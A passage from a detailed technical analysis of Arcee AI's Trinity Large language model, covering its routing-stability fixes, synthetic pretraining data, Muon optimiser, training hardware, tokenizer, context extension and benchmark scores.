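4. It added a small balance penalty to the loss, with a weight of 10⁻⁴, calculated separately for each training sequence.
5. It raised the number of dense layers at the start of the network from three to six.
6. It stopped tokens from attending to other documents packed into the same training sequence.

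After that, MaxVio stopped climbing, the experts kept roughly equal loads, and the loss fell smoothly.

The fourth change, a sequence penalty, complements SMEBU. SMEBU evens out loads over a whole batch of about 100 million tokens, but a batch can be balanced overall even if each sequence in it relies on a few experts. The penalty discourages that reliance and, unlike SMEBU's bias, changes the router's own parameters.

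Accounts of the second change, dropping 8-bit training, differ slightly. Atkins told Interconnects that Arcee "ended up not doing" it because the company was already trying so many new things. According to the technical report, Arcee switched off its 8-bit code after the runs had failed. Most likely, the early runs used 8-bit training and the final one did not.

The third change did not take effect at all. Adding the same number to all of the model's final scores leaves the resulting probabilities unchanged, so ordinary training does little to control the scores' overall level. Z-loss adds a penalty for that level:

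z-loss = weight × (log of the sum of exp(score) over the vocabulary)²

Arcee meant to use a z-loss weight of 10⁻⁴, but a bug in the training code set it to zero. The largest scores kept growing, which concerned Arcee enough to add z-loss mid-run. By then, larger weights destabilised the network, so Arcee had to use 10⁻⁶, a hundredth of the planned value. This stopped the scores from growing. Arcee's release post presents z-loss as part of the recipe and doesn't mention the bug.

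So only five of the six changes can have produced the recovery, and nobody knows how much each contributed, because Arcee ran no ablations (experiments that remove one change at a time to measure its effect). Sirovatka and colleagues acknowledge this. The release post leaves out that caveat and credits the balancing rule and the extra dense layers with keeping routing stable.

Arcee probably skipped the ablations because they would have taken too long. At the average speed of the main run, a trillion tokens took about two days on the full cluster, so training to the point of failure once for each of the five changes would have taken about ten days, nearly a third of the time the main run needed. Tests on smaller models would have taken less compute, but they might not have shown the problem. The smaller Mini trained without trouble under the standard rule, with two dense layers and without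 the barrier between documents.

The five changes together probably caused the recovery, since several runs had failed in the same way and three earlier repairs had not lasted. They were enough for one model of this size to train on 17 trillion tokens of this data. It is unknown whether SMEBU was necessary or helped at all. Another developer could copy all five changes with some confidence but has no basis for choosing only one.

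### Zero loss spikes and the ten bad days

Sirovatka and colleagues state that all three Trinity models "completed training with zero loss spikes". For Trinity Large, this describes the run that finished. The statement is compatible with the failed starts, in which the loss levelled off without jumping, but it isn't evidence that the original design was stable or that the recipe worked the first time. Arcee also had to add z-loss during the successful run.

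Arcee AI says the full pre-training run took 33 days, but no source says whether that includes the ten bad days. Atkins's wording suggests that it might. When Interconnects asked whether the final run was stable, he said it was, except at the beginning. Arcee also wrote that it had paid for just over 30 days on the machines.

Other evidence suggests that the ten bad days came before the 33 days of successful training. Replacing three expert layers with dense ones changes the network itself, so Arcee almost certainly had to start again from random parameters, and the tokens from the failed runs would not count towards the 17 trillion. The schedule also allows for 43 days of training. According to the release post, training had already begun about two months before the release, which would leave about two weeks for the later stages. Arcee also carried out post-training on the same cluster,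 so "just over 30 days" cannot cover all its time there. If the 33 days included the bad ones, the successful run took only 23 days and processed about 740 billion tokens a day instead of 515 billion.

### Was the optimiser to blame?

Muon, the optimiser Arcee used for most of the network, may also have contributed to the failures. In a short version of a bachelor's thesis, Hernanz compared it with the more common AdamW on models with 55 million and 108 million active parameters. Early in the smaller model's training, the busiest expert in the first expert layer received about four times its fair share of the tokens under Muon, compared with 1.1 times under AdamW. Halving Muon's learning rate reduced this to 1.7 times.

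Some of this fits Arcee's experience. Lowering the learning rate did help for a while, and extra dense layers give the first router more fully processed input. The sequence penalty may also have mattered. In Hernanz's tests, one with the same weight as Arcee's reduced the extra overload under Muon from 2.9 to 1.7 times the fair share. A bias that moved four times as fast also removed most of the overload, which seems to conflict with SMEBU's design, because its largest step is smaller than usual. But the overload in these small models appeared within a few hundred steps, while Arcee's runs looked healthy for thousands of steps.

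Two larger models that Hernanz described had trouble more like Arcee's. In early runs of Laguna M.1, trained with Muon, the experts collapsed one layer after another from about 450 billion tokens onwards. Those runs left out a common adjustment to the size of Muon's updates, but so did Arcee's successful run, as well as its earlier ones, so the omission cannot be the whole explanation. Nemotron 3 Ultra had a similar problem when trained with AdamW, which shows that expert usage in large models can become unbalanced without Muon. The busiest expert in its first expert layer received 4.8 times its fair share early on and about 12 times by 12 trillion tokens. *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training* reports that Muon helps to preserve balance during training, and that scaling down each layer's contribution in deep networks, as Trinity Large does, helps at the start.

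### Later work on balancing rules

Other developers have also had problems with the fixed step. Hernanz notes that the developers of Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, found that it adapts slowly or oscillates, which is close to Arcee's complaint. They instead calculate each bias directly from the router's recent scores. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that routing can become unstable late in large runs, so it keeps the standard rule but shrinks the step as training goes on. In *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026), a study of brain scans, the standard rule failed to keep the experts balanced, and the researchers replaced it with steps proportional to the error and a limit on the bias itself. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) keeps the bias but adds random noise when choosing among the leading experts, one of several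 changes the researchers found necessary for stable training.

These cases make Arcee's diagnosis more plausible, but none of them uses SMEBU, and many developers still use the fixed step. Hernanz lists DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5.3 and MiMo-V2.6 among the recent models that use it, some with a small balance penalty as well.

The best direct evidence comes from *ID Balancing* (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), in which a team at Alibaba trained models with 18.9 billion parameters and 768 experts per layer, three of them active for each token. Under the standard rule, MaxVio peaked at 211 during training. It peaked at 15 under a rule that takes larger steps when the error is larger and adds a further correction when the imbalance is getting worse. Most of the improvement came from scaling the step to the error, which SMEBU also does. But the final loss was 1.7426 under both rules, so even the severe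 early imbalance did no visible damage to the finished model.

Hou and Yurtsever found much the same in smaller models, which they switched from one kind of text to another halfway through training. With 16 experts, the standard fixed-step rule and a proportional one ended with similar MaxVio values, 0.33 and 0.30. With 64 experts, the values were 0.80 and 0.40. This supports Arcee's view that the fixed step works less well as the number of experts grows. Again, the models predicted text about equally well under both rules.

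Both of these proportional rules lack the clamp that Arcee considered important. Wang and colleagues had tried an unclamped rule in 2024 and found slightly better balance but no better performance, so they kept the fixed step. Their results are hard to reconcile with Arcee's preliminary test, in which the unclamped version became unstable later in training. Differences in the size of the correction or the length of the runs may explain the discrepancy.

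Few published studies test SMEBU. In *Causal Routing Bias for Aux-Loss-Free MoE Training*, Chang (2026) tried both DeepSeek's rule and Arcee's in small experiments, noted how hard balancing is, and proposed another method. In *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training*, Chen, Li and colleagues call existing balancing methods largely heuristic and offer a rule derived from an explicit mathematical objective. Neither Jin and colleagues nor Hou and Yurtsever included SMEBU in their comparisons, though their experiments might not have reproduced Arcee's failure anyway. The longest run Jin and colleagues report covered 560 billion tokens, and Arcee's runs still looked healthy at that point.

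## The training data, the main run and its small experiments

Once the routing was stable, Arcee trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens from a 20-trillion-token corpus prepared by DatologyAI. DatologyAI built the corpus entirely from public sources, according to its *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026). The paper lists DCLM, FineWeb and the non-synthetic part of Nemotron-CC, three large open collections of filtered web pages, as sources of English web text. For other languages, DatologyAI used FineWeb2.

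More than 8 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens are synthetic, meaning a language model wrote them. Sirovatka and colleagues count about 6.5 trillion synthetic tokens of web text, 1 trillion in languages other than English and 0.8 trillion of code. They call this one of the largest documented efforts to generate synthetic data, which is plausible, since Nvidia's Nemotron-CC, an earlier large project, had about 2 trillion synthetic tokens.

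The technical report gives a figure of more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the larger corpus from which Arcee sampled the 17 trillion training tokens. If Arcee sampled that corpus evenly, as the report states, the model saw about 7 trillion synthetic tokens, roughly 40% of its training text. The Decoder instead wrote that more than 8 trillion of the 17 trillion training tokens were synthetic.

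### How rephrasing works

The simplest way to make synthetic text is to ask a strong model to write from its own knowledge. This is expensive at scale, and the results inherit the model's gaps and mistakes. DatologyAI instead had models rewrite real documents:

1. Filtering software scores web pages and code files and keeps the best ones.
2. A language model receives one document with an instruction to rewrite it in a particular form.
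3. The rewritten text joins the training data, alongside ordinary documents.

A rambling forum thread about a leaking tap might become a list of questions and answers, or a numbered repair guide. The facts come from the thread, so the rewriting model doesn't need to know much about plumbing, though it can still introduce errors. Trinity's web data builds on the method described in DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* (2025), which suggests that rewriting may help partly because only 2.7% of web text is conversational, while people mostly use language models for conversation.

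DatologyAI found little benefit from using rewriting models larger than 3 billion parameters. It used as many as 2,048 H100 chips at a time to generate Trinity's synthetic text, but has not named the models it used. If they had 3 billion parameters, processing the original text and generating 8.3 trillion tokens would have taken about 10²³ operations, or 7 to 8% of the computation used to train Trinity Large.

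### Does synthetic text help?

In *BeyondWeb*, DatologyAI trained models with 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens each. A model trained on 40% rephrased text and 60% ordinary web pages averaged 63.7% on 14 tests, compared with 56.6% for one trained on ordinary pages alone. The first model reached the second's final score after about an eighth of the training.

Rephrasing doesn't account for all of that advantage, because DatologyAI rephrased carefully selected pages and compared the result with a dataset that had only minimal filtering. The advantage was 2.6 percentage points over Nemotron-CC's synthetic text, which also came from selected pages. DatologyAI also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the method.

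Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), at Hugging Face and elsewhere, got more mixed results in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on half rephrased and half original text. Turning pages into mathematical word problems with worked solutions gave an average score of 15.3, compared with 13.8 for the best dataset of ordinary pages. But two simple prompts taken from *BeyondWeb*, which ask for a summary or a continuation, gave scores of 13.0 and 13.7. This test doesn't contradict DatologyAI's results, because its full method mixes many kinds of rewriting. But the rewriting instructions matter a great deal, and DatologyAI has not published the ones it used for Trinity.

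Niklaus and colleagues agree that small rewriting models are enough. With the mathematics prompt, text rewritten by a 1-billion-parameter model gave better results than text rewritten by a 27-billion-parameter model. This roughly held when the model being trained had 6.2 billion parameters.

Trinity Large is far bigger than that, but experiments with rewrites by a 1.7-billion-parameter model suggest that text from small models need not hold it back. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 32% rewritten text, using a tenth of the computation used to train the rewriter. The model predicted text better than the rewriter on 10 of 16 sources, though the rewriter was slightly better on average. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports much smaller experiments in which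 a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained more from synthetic text than a 300-million-parameter model did.

Roberts and colleagues also found that the best share of rewritten text rises with the amount of computation. For predicting general text, it rose from under 10% in their smallest runs to 32% in their largest, where their fitted curve levels off. For question answering, the curve levels off at 77%. Trinity's 40% lies between the two, but the comparison is only a rough guide because Arcee used about 130 times as much computation as the largest run in the study.

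DatologyAI's *Insights from Multilingual Curation* provides the most direct evidence about Trinity's own corpus. The company trained models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on a random sample of one trillion tokens from that corpus. The models matched rival open models on knowledge, science and reading tests in 13 languages with a tenth to a quarter of the computation. This is good evidence for the quality of the corpus as a whole, at least on those subjects. But DatologyAI did not train a version without the synthetic text, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from rephrasing and how much from filtering.

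### Three phases

DatologyAI arranged the corpus in three phases. The first is mostly general web text. Later phases contain more code, mathematics and science, and better documents within each subject. The idea is to put the most useful text near the end, when less training follows that might overwrite what the model learns from it. Nobody has published the full proportions.

The sources disagree about how long the phases were. Sirovatka and colleagues write that Arcee sampled its 17 trillion tokens in the same 13:4:3 ratio as the corpus, while Arcee AI's release post gives round figures of 10, 4 and 3 trillion.

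| Phase | Full corpus (trillions) | Used, from the report's ratio (trillions) | Used, from the release post (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 11.05 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.40 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.55 | 3 |

By the release post's figures, Arcee used all of the last two phases and dropped 3 trillion tokens from the first, which would then end at 10 trillion. Arcee saved the TrueBase checkpoint at that point, which slightly favours the post's account because the end of a phase would be a natural place to save one. The two accounts differ slightly in the share of training given to the later, more specialised phases, which is 41% by the post's figures and 35% by the other account.

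The share of text in other languages also rose. In its trillion-token runs, DatologyAI used 5% in the first phase, 10% in the second and 20% in the third. The phases were in the ratio 65:25:10, so the overall share was 7.75%. DatologyAI gives the same overall figure for Trinity Large, but with the phase lengths in the table, the same percentages would give 8.3% or 8.8%.

The corpus covers 14 languages besides English. DatologyAI tested its approach on 13 of them, all except Italian, with models trained half on English and half on one other language. Better English data alone improved results in 12 of the 13 languages, by 3.9% on average. Filtering and rephrasing the text in the other language as well raised the gain to 16.9%. A low share of text in other languages is therefore less of a handicap if that text is good.

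### Why Muon was a bet

Arcee had trained AFM-4.5B with the AdamW optimiser. For the Trinity models it switched to Muon and kept AdamW only for the input and output matrices. Atkins told Interconnects that this was "one of our bigger bets".

At each training step, the software calculates a gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each parameter on the loss. AdamW treats every parameter separately and scales its change by the recent size of its gradients. Muon handles a whole matrix at once. It keeps a running sum of recent gradients, M, and removes the differences in strength between its directions:

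M = U S Vᵀ

update = −learning rate × U Vᵀ

The first line breaks M into perpendicular directions, held in U and V, and their strengths, held in S. Suppose M has a strength of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another. Muon replaces both with 1, so the matrix also learns in directions where the gradient is weak. In practice, Muon approximates the result with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, which takes much less computation than finding U, S and V.

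Muon also needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one running value per parameter instead of two. At 32 bits per value, this saves about 1.6 TB for each copy of the 398-billion-parameter model. But Arcee chose Muon mainly because it lowers the loss more for the same amount of text and works well with larger batches.

When Arcee chose Muon in mid-2025, it had little evidence at this scale. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with Muon, so Arcee knew that the method could produce a good large model. But nobody had trained a model of that size with both optimisers to compare them. Software for running Muon across thousands of chips was not widely available either, so Arcee had to adapt an existing implementation. Arcee reduced the risk by training Nano and Mini with Muon first and by leaving out multi-token prediction, a technique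 in which a model learns to predict several tokens ahead.

Later experiments support the choice of Muon, at least for pre-training. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026), models with 1.2 billion parameters reached a loss of 2.738 with Muon and 2.801 with AdamW at the larger of two data budgets. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) describes a test on a model closer to Trinity, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens of text. Even with batches two and three times as large, Muon gave a lower loss than AdamW and no loss spikes. AdamW became unstable as the batch grew.

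The advantage may not survive fine-tuning. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that once models had trained on enough text, those trained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than those trained with Muon. Larger models reached that point with fewer tokens per parameter. Trinity Large was trained on about 43 tokens per parameter, or 1,300 per active parameter, and it is unclear which ratio matters for a mixture of experts. The finding could matter a lot to Arcee, whose business is adapting base models to customers' tasks. The paper appeared ten months after Trinity Large, so Arcee could not have taken it into account.

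### Thirty-three days on new hardware

Arcee trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips, eight to a server. It spread each layer's 256 experts over the eight chips of a server, 32 to a chip, so tokens travelled to their experts over the fast links inside the server. The slower network between servers, which used InfiniBand according to NVIDIA, carried the rest of the traffic. Each group of 128 chips shared one copy of the parameters, making 16 copies in all.

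The training sequences were 8,192 tokens long. Each batch initially contained 12,288 sequences, or about 101 million tokens. After 4.9 trillion tokens, Arcee raised this to 16,384 sequences, or about 134 million tokens, to make better use of the chips. A larger batch means fewer updates for the same amount of text, and beyond a certain size the model learns less from each token. Arcee accepted this risk partly because Muon tolerates larger batches than AdamW. At these batch sizes, the whole run took about 139,000 steps, averaging roughly 20 seconds each.

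Arcee raised the learning rate over the first 2,000 steps to 0.0008 for Muon and 0.0002 for AdamW. Late in the run, it gradually lowered both rates to a tenth of those peaks. During the later training on long documents, it kept lowering them to a twentieth of the peaks, so it did not have to raise the learning rate again.

Because the chips were so new, individual ones failed intermittently until firmware updates reduced the problem. Atkins told Interconnects that the data centre also took the cluster offline for a couple of days to fix bugs. Arcee kept spare servers ready, made restarts as fast as it could and set an alarm to go off if three minutes passed without a completed step.

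Software caused delays too. Early test versions of PyTorch, the library underneath the training code, did not fully support the B300, and later ones ran more slowly on it, so the team searched the versions in between for one that worked. In the slides for his talk *Trinity Large & torchtitan*, Sirovatka (2026), an engineer at Prime Intellect, reports that one upgrade slowed training by 10% and a later one sped it up by about 5%. He also lists random spikes in gradient size among the problems, and gives his solution as "one golden goose run". The spikes are compatible with Arcee's claim of zero loss spikes, since a gradient can jump for a step without visibly affecting the loss.

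### How much of the chips' speed Arcee used

A common estimate of training computation is six operations per active parameter per token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, are for the prediction, and four are for working out the gradients:

6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion = 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This took 33 days on 2,048 chips, or 1.62 million chip-hours. Each chip averaged about 230 trillion operations per second.

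NVIDIA rates a server with eight B300 chips at 36 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second. This figure assumes a shortcut that skips zeros in the parameters, which is unrelated to Trinity's sparse routing. Without the shortcut, the rate is 18 quadrillion per server, or 2.25 quadrillion per chip. Arcee therefore used about 10% of this lower peak rate.

The estimate leaves out the comparison of queries with keys and the averaging of values in the attention layers. At 8,192 tokens per sequence, these steps add at most 19% to the computation, and less in practice because tokens can't attend to other documents in the same sequence. Including them raises the share of the peak to at most 12%.

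This is a low figure, and the model's design probably explains much of it. Sirovatka's slides list its narrow vectors and sparse routing among the main difficulties. Both break the work into relatively small matrix multiplications, which make it hard to keep a very fast chip busy. The 33 days also include any time Arcee lost to faults and restarts during the main run. Atkins said it was a little frightening to know that "we're not getting the most out of these". Arcee had also already abandoned 8-bit arithmetic, which has twice the peak rate, after its early runs collapsed.

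The design is reasonable despite the low share of the peak, because a conventional model with 400 billion parameters would need about 30 times as much computation for the same text. Even at four times the efficiency, training such a model would have taken Arcee around eight months on this cluster.

### A tokenizer that saved 29%

Like most developers, Arcee used byte-pair encoding to split text into tokens. This method starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Arcee continued until it had about 200,000 tokens. Merges normally don't cross spaces, so a token can't contain more than one word. SuperBPE removes that limit partway through the merging, so common phrases such as "in order to" can become single tokens.

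Arcee tried its own version of SuperBPE, which needed about 29% fewer tokens for English text and 27% fewer for the step-by-step output of reasoning models. But unlike the models in the original SuperBPE work, the small models Arcee trained with it did not score better on test tasks, and Arcee went back to the standard method.

Sirovatka and colleagues don't give the size of these models or their scores, or say whether the models with the two tokenizers were trained on the same number of tokens or the same amount of text. If the number of tokens was the same, the SuperBPE models were trained on about 40% more text without scoring better, which is a good reason to drop the method. If the amount of text was the same, equal scores would have been a success, because the SuperBPE models would have needed 29% fewer tokens. A finished model with SuperBPE would also generate English in fewer steps,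 which might have been worth having for a company so concerned with efficiency, even without better scores.

The tokenizer Arcee kept is less efficient in Asian languages because Arcee trained it before DatologyAI had finished the multilingual data. It uses 37% more tokens for Korean than the tokenizer of OpenAI's gpt-oss, and 12% more for Chinese than DeepSeek's. For English, it uses slightly fewer tokens than either. It splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the right, so 1234567 becomes 1, 234 and 567. Earlier research had found that this helps with arithmetic.

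### Shuffling long documents

Training software usually joins documents end to end and cuts the result into sequences. A million-token document fills about 122 consecutive sequences. If many of these land in the same batch or in neighbouring batches, several training steps push the model too far towards one subject, and later steps have to correct for it.

Arcee's solution, the Random Sequential Document Buffer, keeps thousands of documents open at once and tracks how far it has read in each. To fill a sequence, it picks a document at random, reads on from where it last stopped and, if there is still room, picks another. The parts of a long document stay in order but are spread over many batches, and no text is discarded.

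To measure the effect, Arcee used the gap between the worst and the average loss among the small groups of sequences that make up a batch:

batch imbalance = highest group loss − mean group loss

Arcee ran a small controlled test with and without the buffer. The buffer reduced imbalance by 46%, improved the loss and made extreme jumps in the size of the gradients much rarer. Without it, Arcee needed a batch seven times as large to get the imbalance equally low. Sirovatka and colleagues don't report the model's size or how much the loss improved.

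After these good results, Arcee added the buffer to the main run just before phase 3. Imbalance then fell by a factor of 4.2, and the variation in loss from step to step fell by a factor of 2.4. That is much more than in the small test, where a 46% drop corresponds to a factor of 1.9. But the data changed at the same time, as Sirovatka and colleagues acknowledge, and a more uniform mix of text could reduce imbalance by itself. The buffer probably made the last part of the run smoother. It is unknown whether it improved the finished model, because it was used for less than a fifth of the training and Arcee had no second run to compare.

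### Stretching the context window

After pre-training, Arcee trained the model on 117 billion more tokens to extend its context window from 8,192 to 262,144 tokens (256K). It favoured long documents from the original corpus and added scanned PDFs, textbooks and whole code repositories. In early trials, the model recovered faster when Arcee extended only the global attention layers' windows, so Arcee left the local layers' windows at 4,096 tokens.

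Arcee relied on one test, a version of "needle in a haystack", to choose between settings quickly. The test hides several short facts, such as a number assigned to a name, in a long text and asks the model for one of them, with the others serving as decoys. A score of 1 means the model always finds the right fact.

| Model | Length in training | Length in test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, first attempt | 128K | 128K | 0.38 |
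| Nano, longer sequences | 256K | 128K | 0.548 |
| Nano, final | 256K | 128K | 0.864 |
| Mini, final | 128K | 128K | 0.888 |
| Large | 256K | 256K | 0.994 |
| Large | 256K | 512K | 0.976 |
| Large | 256K | 1M | 0.42 |

The first two rows show that training on sequences longer than the target length helps, as other developers had found. Better data and settings then helped even more. Sirovatka and colleagues also conclude that larger models are easier to extend. The scores are consistent with this, but the three models also differ in data, depth and attention.

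Trinity Large's score at 512K is the most striking result, because the model had never trained on sequences of that length. The score fits the purpose of leaving position information out of the global layers. Based on this score, Arcee advertises a native context window of 512K, though "native" is a generous term here. At 1M tokens, the model missed more than half of the facts.

These scores measure only whether a model can find a stated fact. A model can score very well and still be poor at following an argument through a long report, combining evidence from distant chapters or noticing that two contracts conflict. Arcee also used this test to choose its data and settings, so the scores probably overstate how well the model would do on long-text tasks Arcee did not tune for. Sirovatka and colleagues report no test of reasoning over long texts.

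## Arcee's own benchmark scores

The needle test measures one narrow skill. Developers measure most others with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. Arcee has published benchmark scores for all four checkpoints of Trinity Large and uses them to compare the model with GLM-4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick.

### The base models

To test a base model, developers usually put a few solved examples before the question and let the model continue the pattern. On many multiple-choice tests, the testing software compares the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers and takes the most probable one as its choice, instead of having the model write an answer. On mathematics and programming tests, the model writes out a solution and the software checks it.

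Arcee AI's model card for Base, *Trinity-Large-Base*, gives the number of solved examples, the scoring rule and the margin of error for every test. The table compares Base's scores with those of TrueBase and those that *GLM-4.5* reports for Z.ai's base model. All scores are percentages, and a dash means Z.ai gives no score for that test.

| Test | What it asks | TrueBase | Base | GLM-4.5 Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
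| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects | 78.5 | 82.6 | 86.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version with up to ten options per question | 51.6 | 66.0 | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 science questions at graduate level | 40.9 | 43.9 | – |
| BBH | Logic and language puzzles, such as tracking objects that people swap | 57.8 | 65.7 | 86.2 |
| MATH500 | 500 competition mathematics problems | 48.2 | 65.2 | 61.0 |
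| GSM8K | School arithmetic in words | 80.4 | 91.4 | 79.4 |
| MBPP+ | Short Python programs | 81.0 | 88.6 | – |
| TriviaQA | Quiz questions | 81.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| HellaSwag | Picking the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene | 88.1 | 90.1 | 87.1 |
| ARC Challenge | School science questions | 62.4 | 65.4 | – |
| WinoGrande | Working out which of two things a sentence refers to | 81.5 | 80.8 | – |

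Trinity Large Base scores higher than GLM-4.5 Base on four of the six tests that both developers report. It scores 3.5 points lower on MMLU and 20.5 points lower on BBH.

The BBH gap is probably mostly due to how the test was run. Arcee's label for GSM8K shows that the solved examples included step-by-step reasoning. Its label for BBH doesn't indicate any, so the model probably had to answer each puzzle without writing out its steps, which is much harder when the puzzle involves five swaps among three people. The five base models in Z.ai's table all score between 86 and 89 on BBH, which suggests that they were allowed to write out their steps.

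Arcee's own comparison supports the same conclusion. Sirovatka and colleagues present it as a bar chart, and their tables list only Trinity's scores. Aigazine, a news site, describes what appears to be the same chart and reports that Trinity, Maverick and GLM-4.5 scored close together even on BBH. If that is right, Arcee must have tested the rivals by its own method, because Z.ai's figure would have left a gap of 20 points. Such a chart would be a better comparison than the table above, since every model would be tested with the same examples and scoring rule.

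Some of Trinity's leads also deserve less weight. Z.ai used internal testing software and does not specify the 500-problem selection for its mathematics score. On GSM8K, it lists 79.4 for GLM-4.5 Base, well below the 87.7 it lists for Maverick's base model and the 92.1 for Kimi K2's. Much of Trinity's 12-point lead on that test therefore comes from an unusually low score for GLM-4.5.

Trinity may also have had an advantage from training on examples for some of these benchmarks. Z.ai states that its base model had no training on instruction data, and Arcee's card lists none for Base either. But Sirovatka and colleagues report that the training on long documents included FLAN, a collection of older language tasks rewritten as instructions. FLAN contains training examples for HellaSwag, WinoGrande, TriviaQA and ARC. The card is inconsistent about whether Base went through that stage. Its introduction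 lists context extension, but its section on limitations says Base had none. Training on these examples does not explain why Trinity leads GLM-4.5 Base on HellaSwag and TriviaQA, because TrueBase, which Arcee saved long before that stage, was already ahead on both.

The MMLU deficit is harder to explain away, because Arcee scored Base in two ways, by comparing probabilities and by reading the model's written answer, and got 82.6 both times. The release post's claim that Base matches and exceeds other open base models is therefore too strong, but the technical report's description of Base as "competitive" is fair.

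It is also a good result for the amount of training compute. Assuming six operations per active parameter per token, Z.ai used about 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations to train GLM-4.5 on 23 trillion tokens, and Arcee used about 30% as many to train Trinity Large.

Over the last seven trillion tokens of training, from TrueBase to Base, the scores in the table rose by 17 points on MATH500, 14 on MMLU-Pro and 11 on GSM8K, but by only about 2 on HellaSwag and TriviaQA. This pattern fits the shift in the data towards mathematics and science, though the lower learning rate may also have helped. The three-point rise on GPQA Diamond is too small to be evidence of improvement, because each score has a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

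### How Arcee turned Base into Preview

Arcee began post-training with supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of public instruction data and its own. A large share of the coding examples came from OpenCode, a program in which a model edits files, runs commands and reads the results. Arcee had models carry out multi-step tasks in OpenCode and recorded every edit, command and test result. From these recordings, a model can learn to change a file, run the tests, read the error message and try again, which it couldn't see in finished programs alone.

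Arcee cut examples off at 64,000 tokens and packed shorter ones together. The learning rate rose to a tenth of its pre-training peak and then fell to zero. A low rate limits how much the new examples can overwrite what the model learned earlier.

A short stage of reinforcement learning followed. Some chips generated replies with a recent copy of the model, while others used the scored replies to update the parameters. Running both at once keeps the chips in use, but the replies always come from a slightly outdated copy.

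A mixture of experts adds another difficulty. Varun Singh, who led pre-training at Arcee, told Interconnects that the software that generates replies and the software that trains the model sometimes pick different experts for the same tokens. The training software then adjusts the parameters as if a slightly different model had written the reply, which can make learning unstable.

Arcee's accounts differ on how many chips this stage used. Sirovatka and colleagues write that it ran on the same 2,048 chips as pre-training, while Atkins said that Arcee had split the servers in half and used about a thousand. The two accounts may describe different runs, since the reasoning model was already in training when Atkins spoke.

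The larger disagreement is over the amount of fine-tuning data, which is 20 billion tokens on Preview's card and 230 billion according to Atkins. Later in the same interview, he said that Arcee had gone "from twenty billion SFT to two hundred and thirty", where SFT means supervised fine-tuning. The 20 billion cannot refer to Arcee's older models, because he said their largest dataset was 5 billion tokens, which Arcee went through about three times. Most likely, Preview was fine-tuned on 20 billion tokens and the reasoning model on 230 billion.

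Atkins told Interconnects that much work remained. He now preferred simple fine-tuning and wanted to make the reinforcement learning more sophisticated. He spoke of going from ten training environments (sets of automatically scored tasks) to a hundred. Arcee had not yet trained the model to make a hundred or so tool calls before replying, as OpenAI's models could.

Z.ai had done far more post-training on GLM-4.5. According to *GLM-4.5*, the company first trained separate specialist models for reasoning, agent work and general conversation. It then fine-tuned a single model on millions of examples that drew on the specialists' output, and put that model through several further rounds of reinforcement learning.

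VentureBeat reports that early users of Preview found it sometimes struggled with multi-step instructions and could be "underwhelming" as an agent. The base model's high score was little help to users who wanted a finished assistant at the time.

### Preview against Llama 4 Maverick

Arcee AI compared Preview with Maverick's instruct version on four tests. Three appear in the table of base-model scores. The fourth, AIME 2025, has 30 problems from an American competition for strong secondary-school students. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing hardly helps.

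Preview scored higher on MMLU and AIME and lower on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. It helps to work out how far the scores could differ by chance before interpreting these results.

A model's score would change somewhat if the test contained different questions of the same difficulty. For a model that answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, the standard error gives the typical size of that change:

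standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

On AIME, Preview's score was 24.0%, so its standard error is √(0.24 × 0.76 / 30), or 7.8 percentage points. Maverick's score of 19.3% has a standard error of 7.2 points. The standard error of the gap between them combines the two:

√( 7.8² + 7.2² ) = 10.6 points

The actual gap is 4.7 points, or about one and a half problems, which is less than half a standard error. As a rule of thumb, a gap smaller than two standard errors could easily be due to chance.

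| Test | Questions | Maverick | Preview | Preview's lead | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 85.5 | 87.2 | +1.7 | 0.4 | 4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 80.5 | 75.2 | −5.3 | 0.5 | 10 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 69.8 | 63.3 | −6.5 | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 19.3 | 24.0 | +4.7 | 10.6 | 0.4 |

The gap on GPQA Diamond is the largest in points, but it is weaker evidence of a real difference than the gap on MMLU, which is the smallest. Only the two MMLU gaps are clearly too large to be chance, and each model leads on one of them.

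The calculation slightly overstates the uncertainty. Both models answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other, so the gap between their scores varies less than the formula assumes. A more exact figure would require per-question results, which Arcee's documents don't include. Preview's loss on GPQA Diamond may well be real, especially as it also lost clearly on MMLU-Pro, the other test of difficult questions.

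The AIME scores of 24.0% and 19.3% must both be averages over several attempts, because neither corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 30. Averaging reduces the effect of luck in the model's replies, but not the uncertainty from having only 30 problems. Sirovatka and colleagues give Preview's score as 24.36%, presumably from a different set of attempts.

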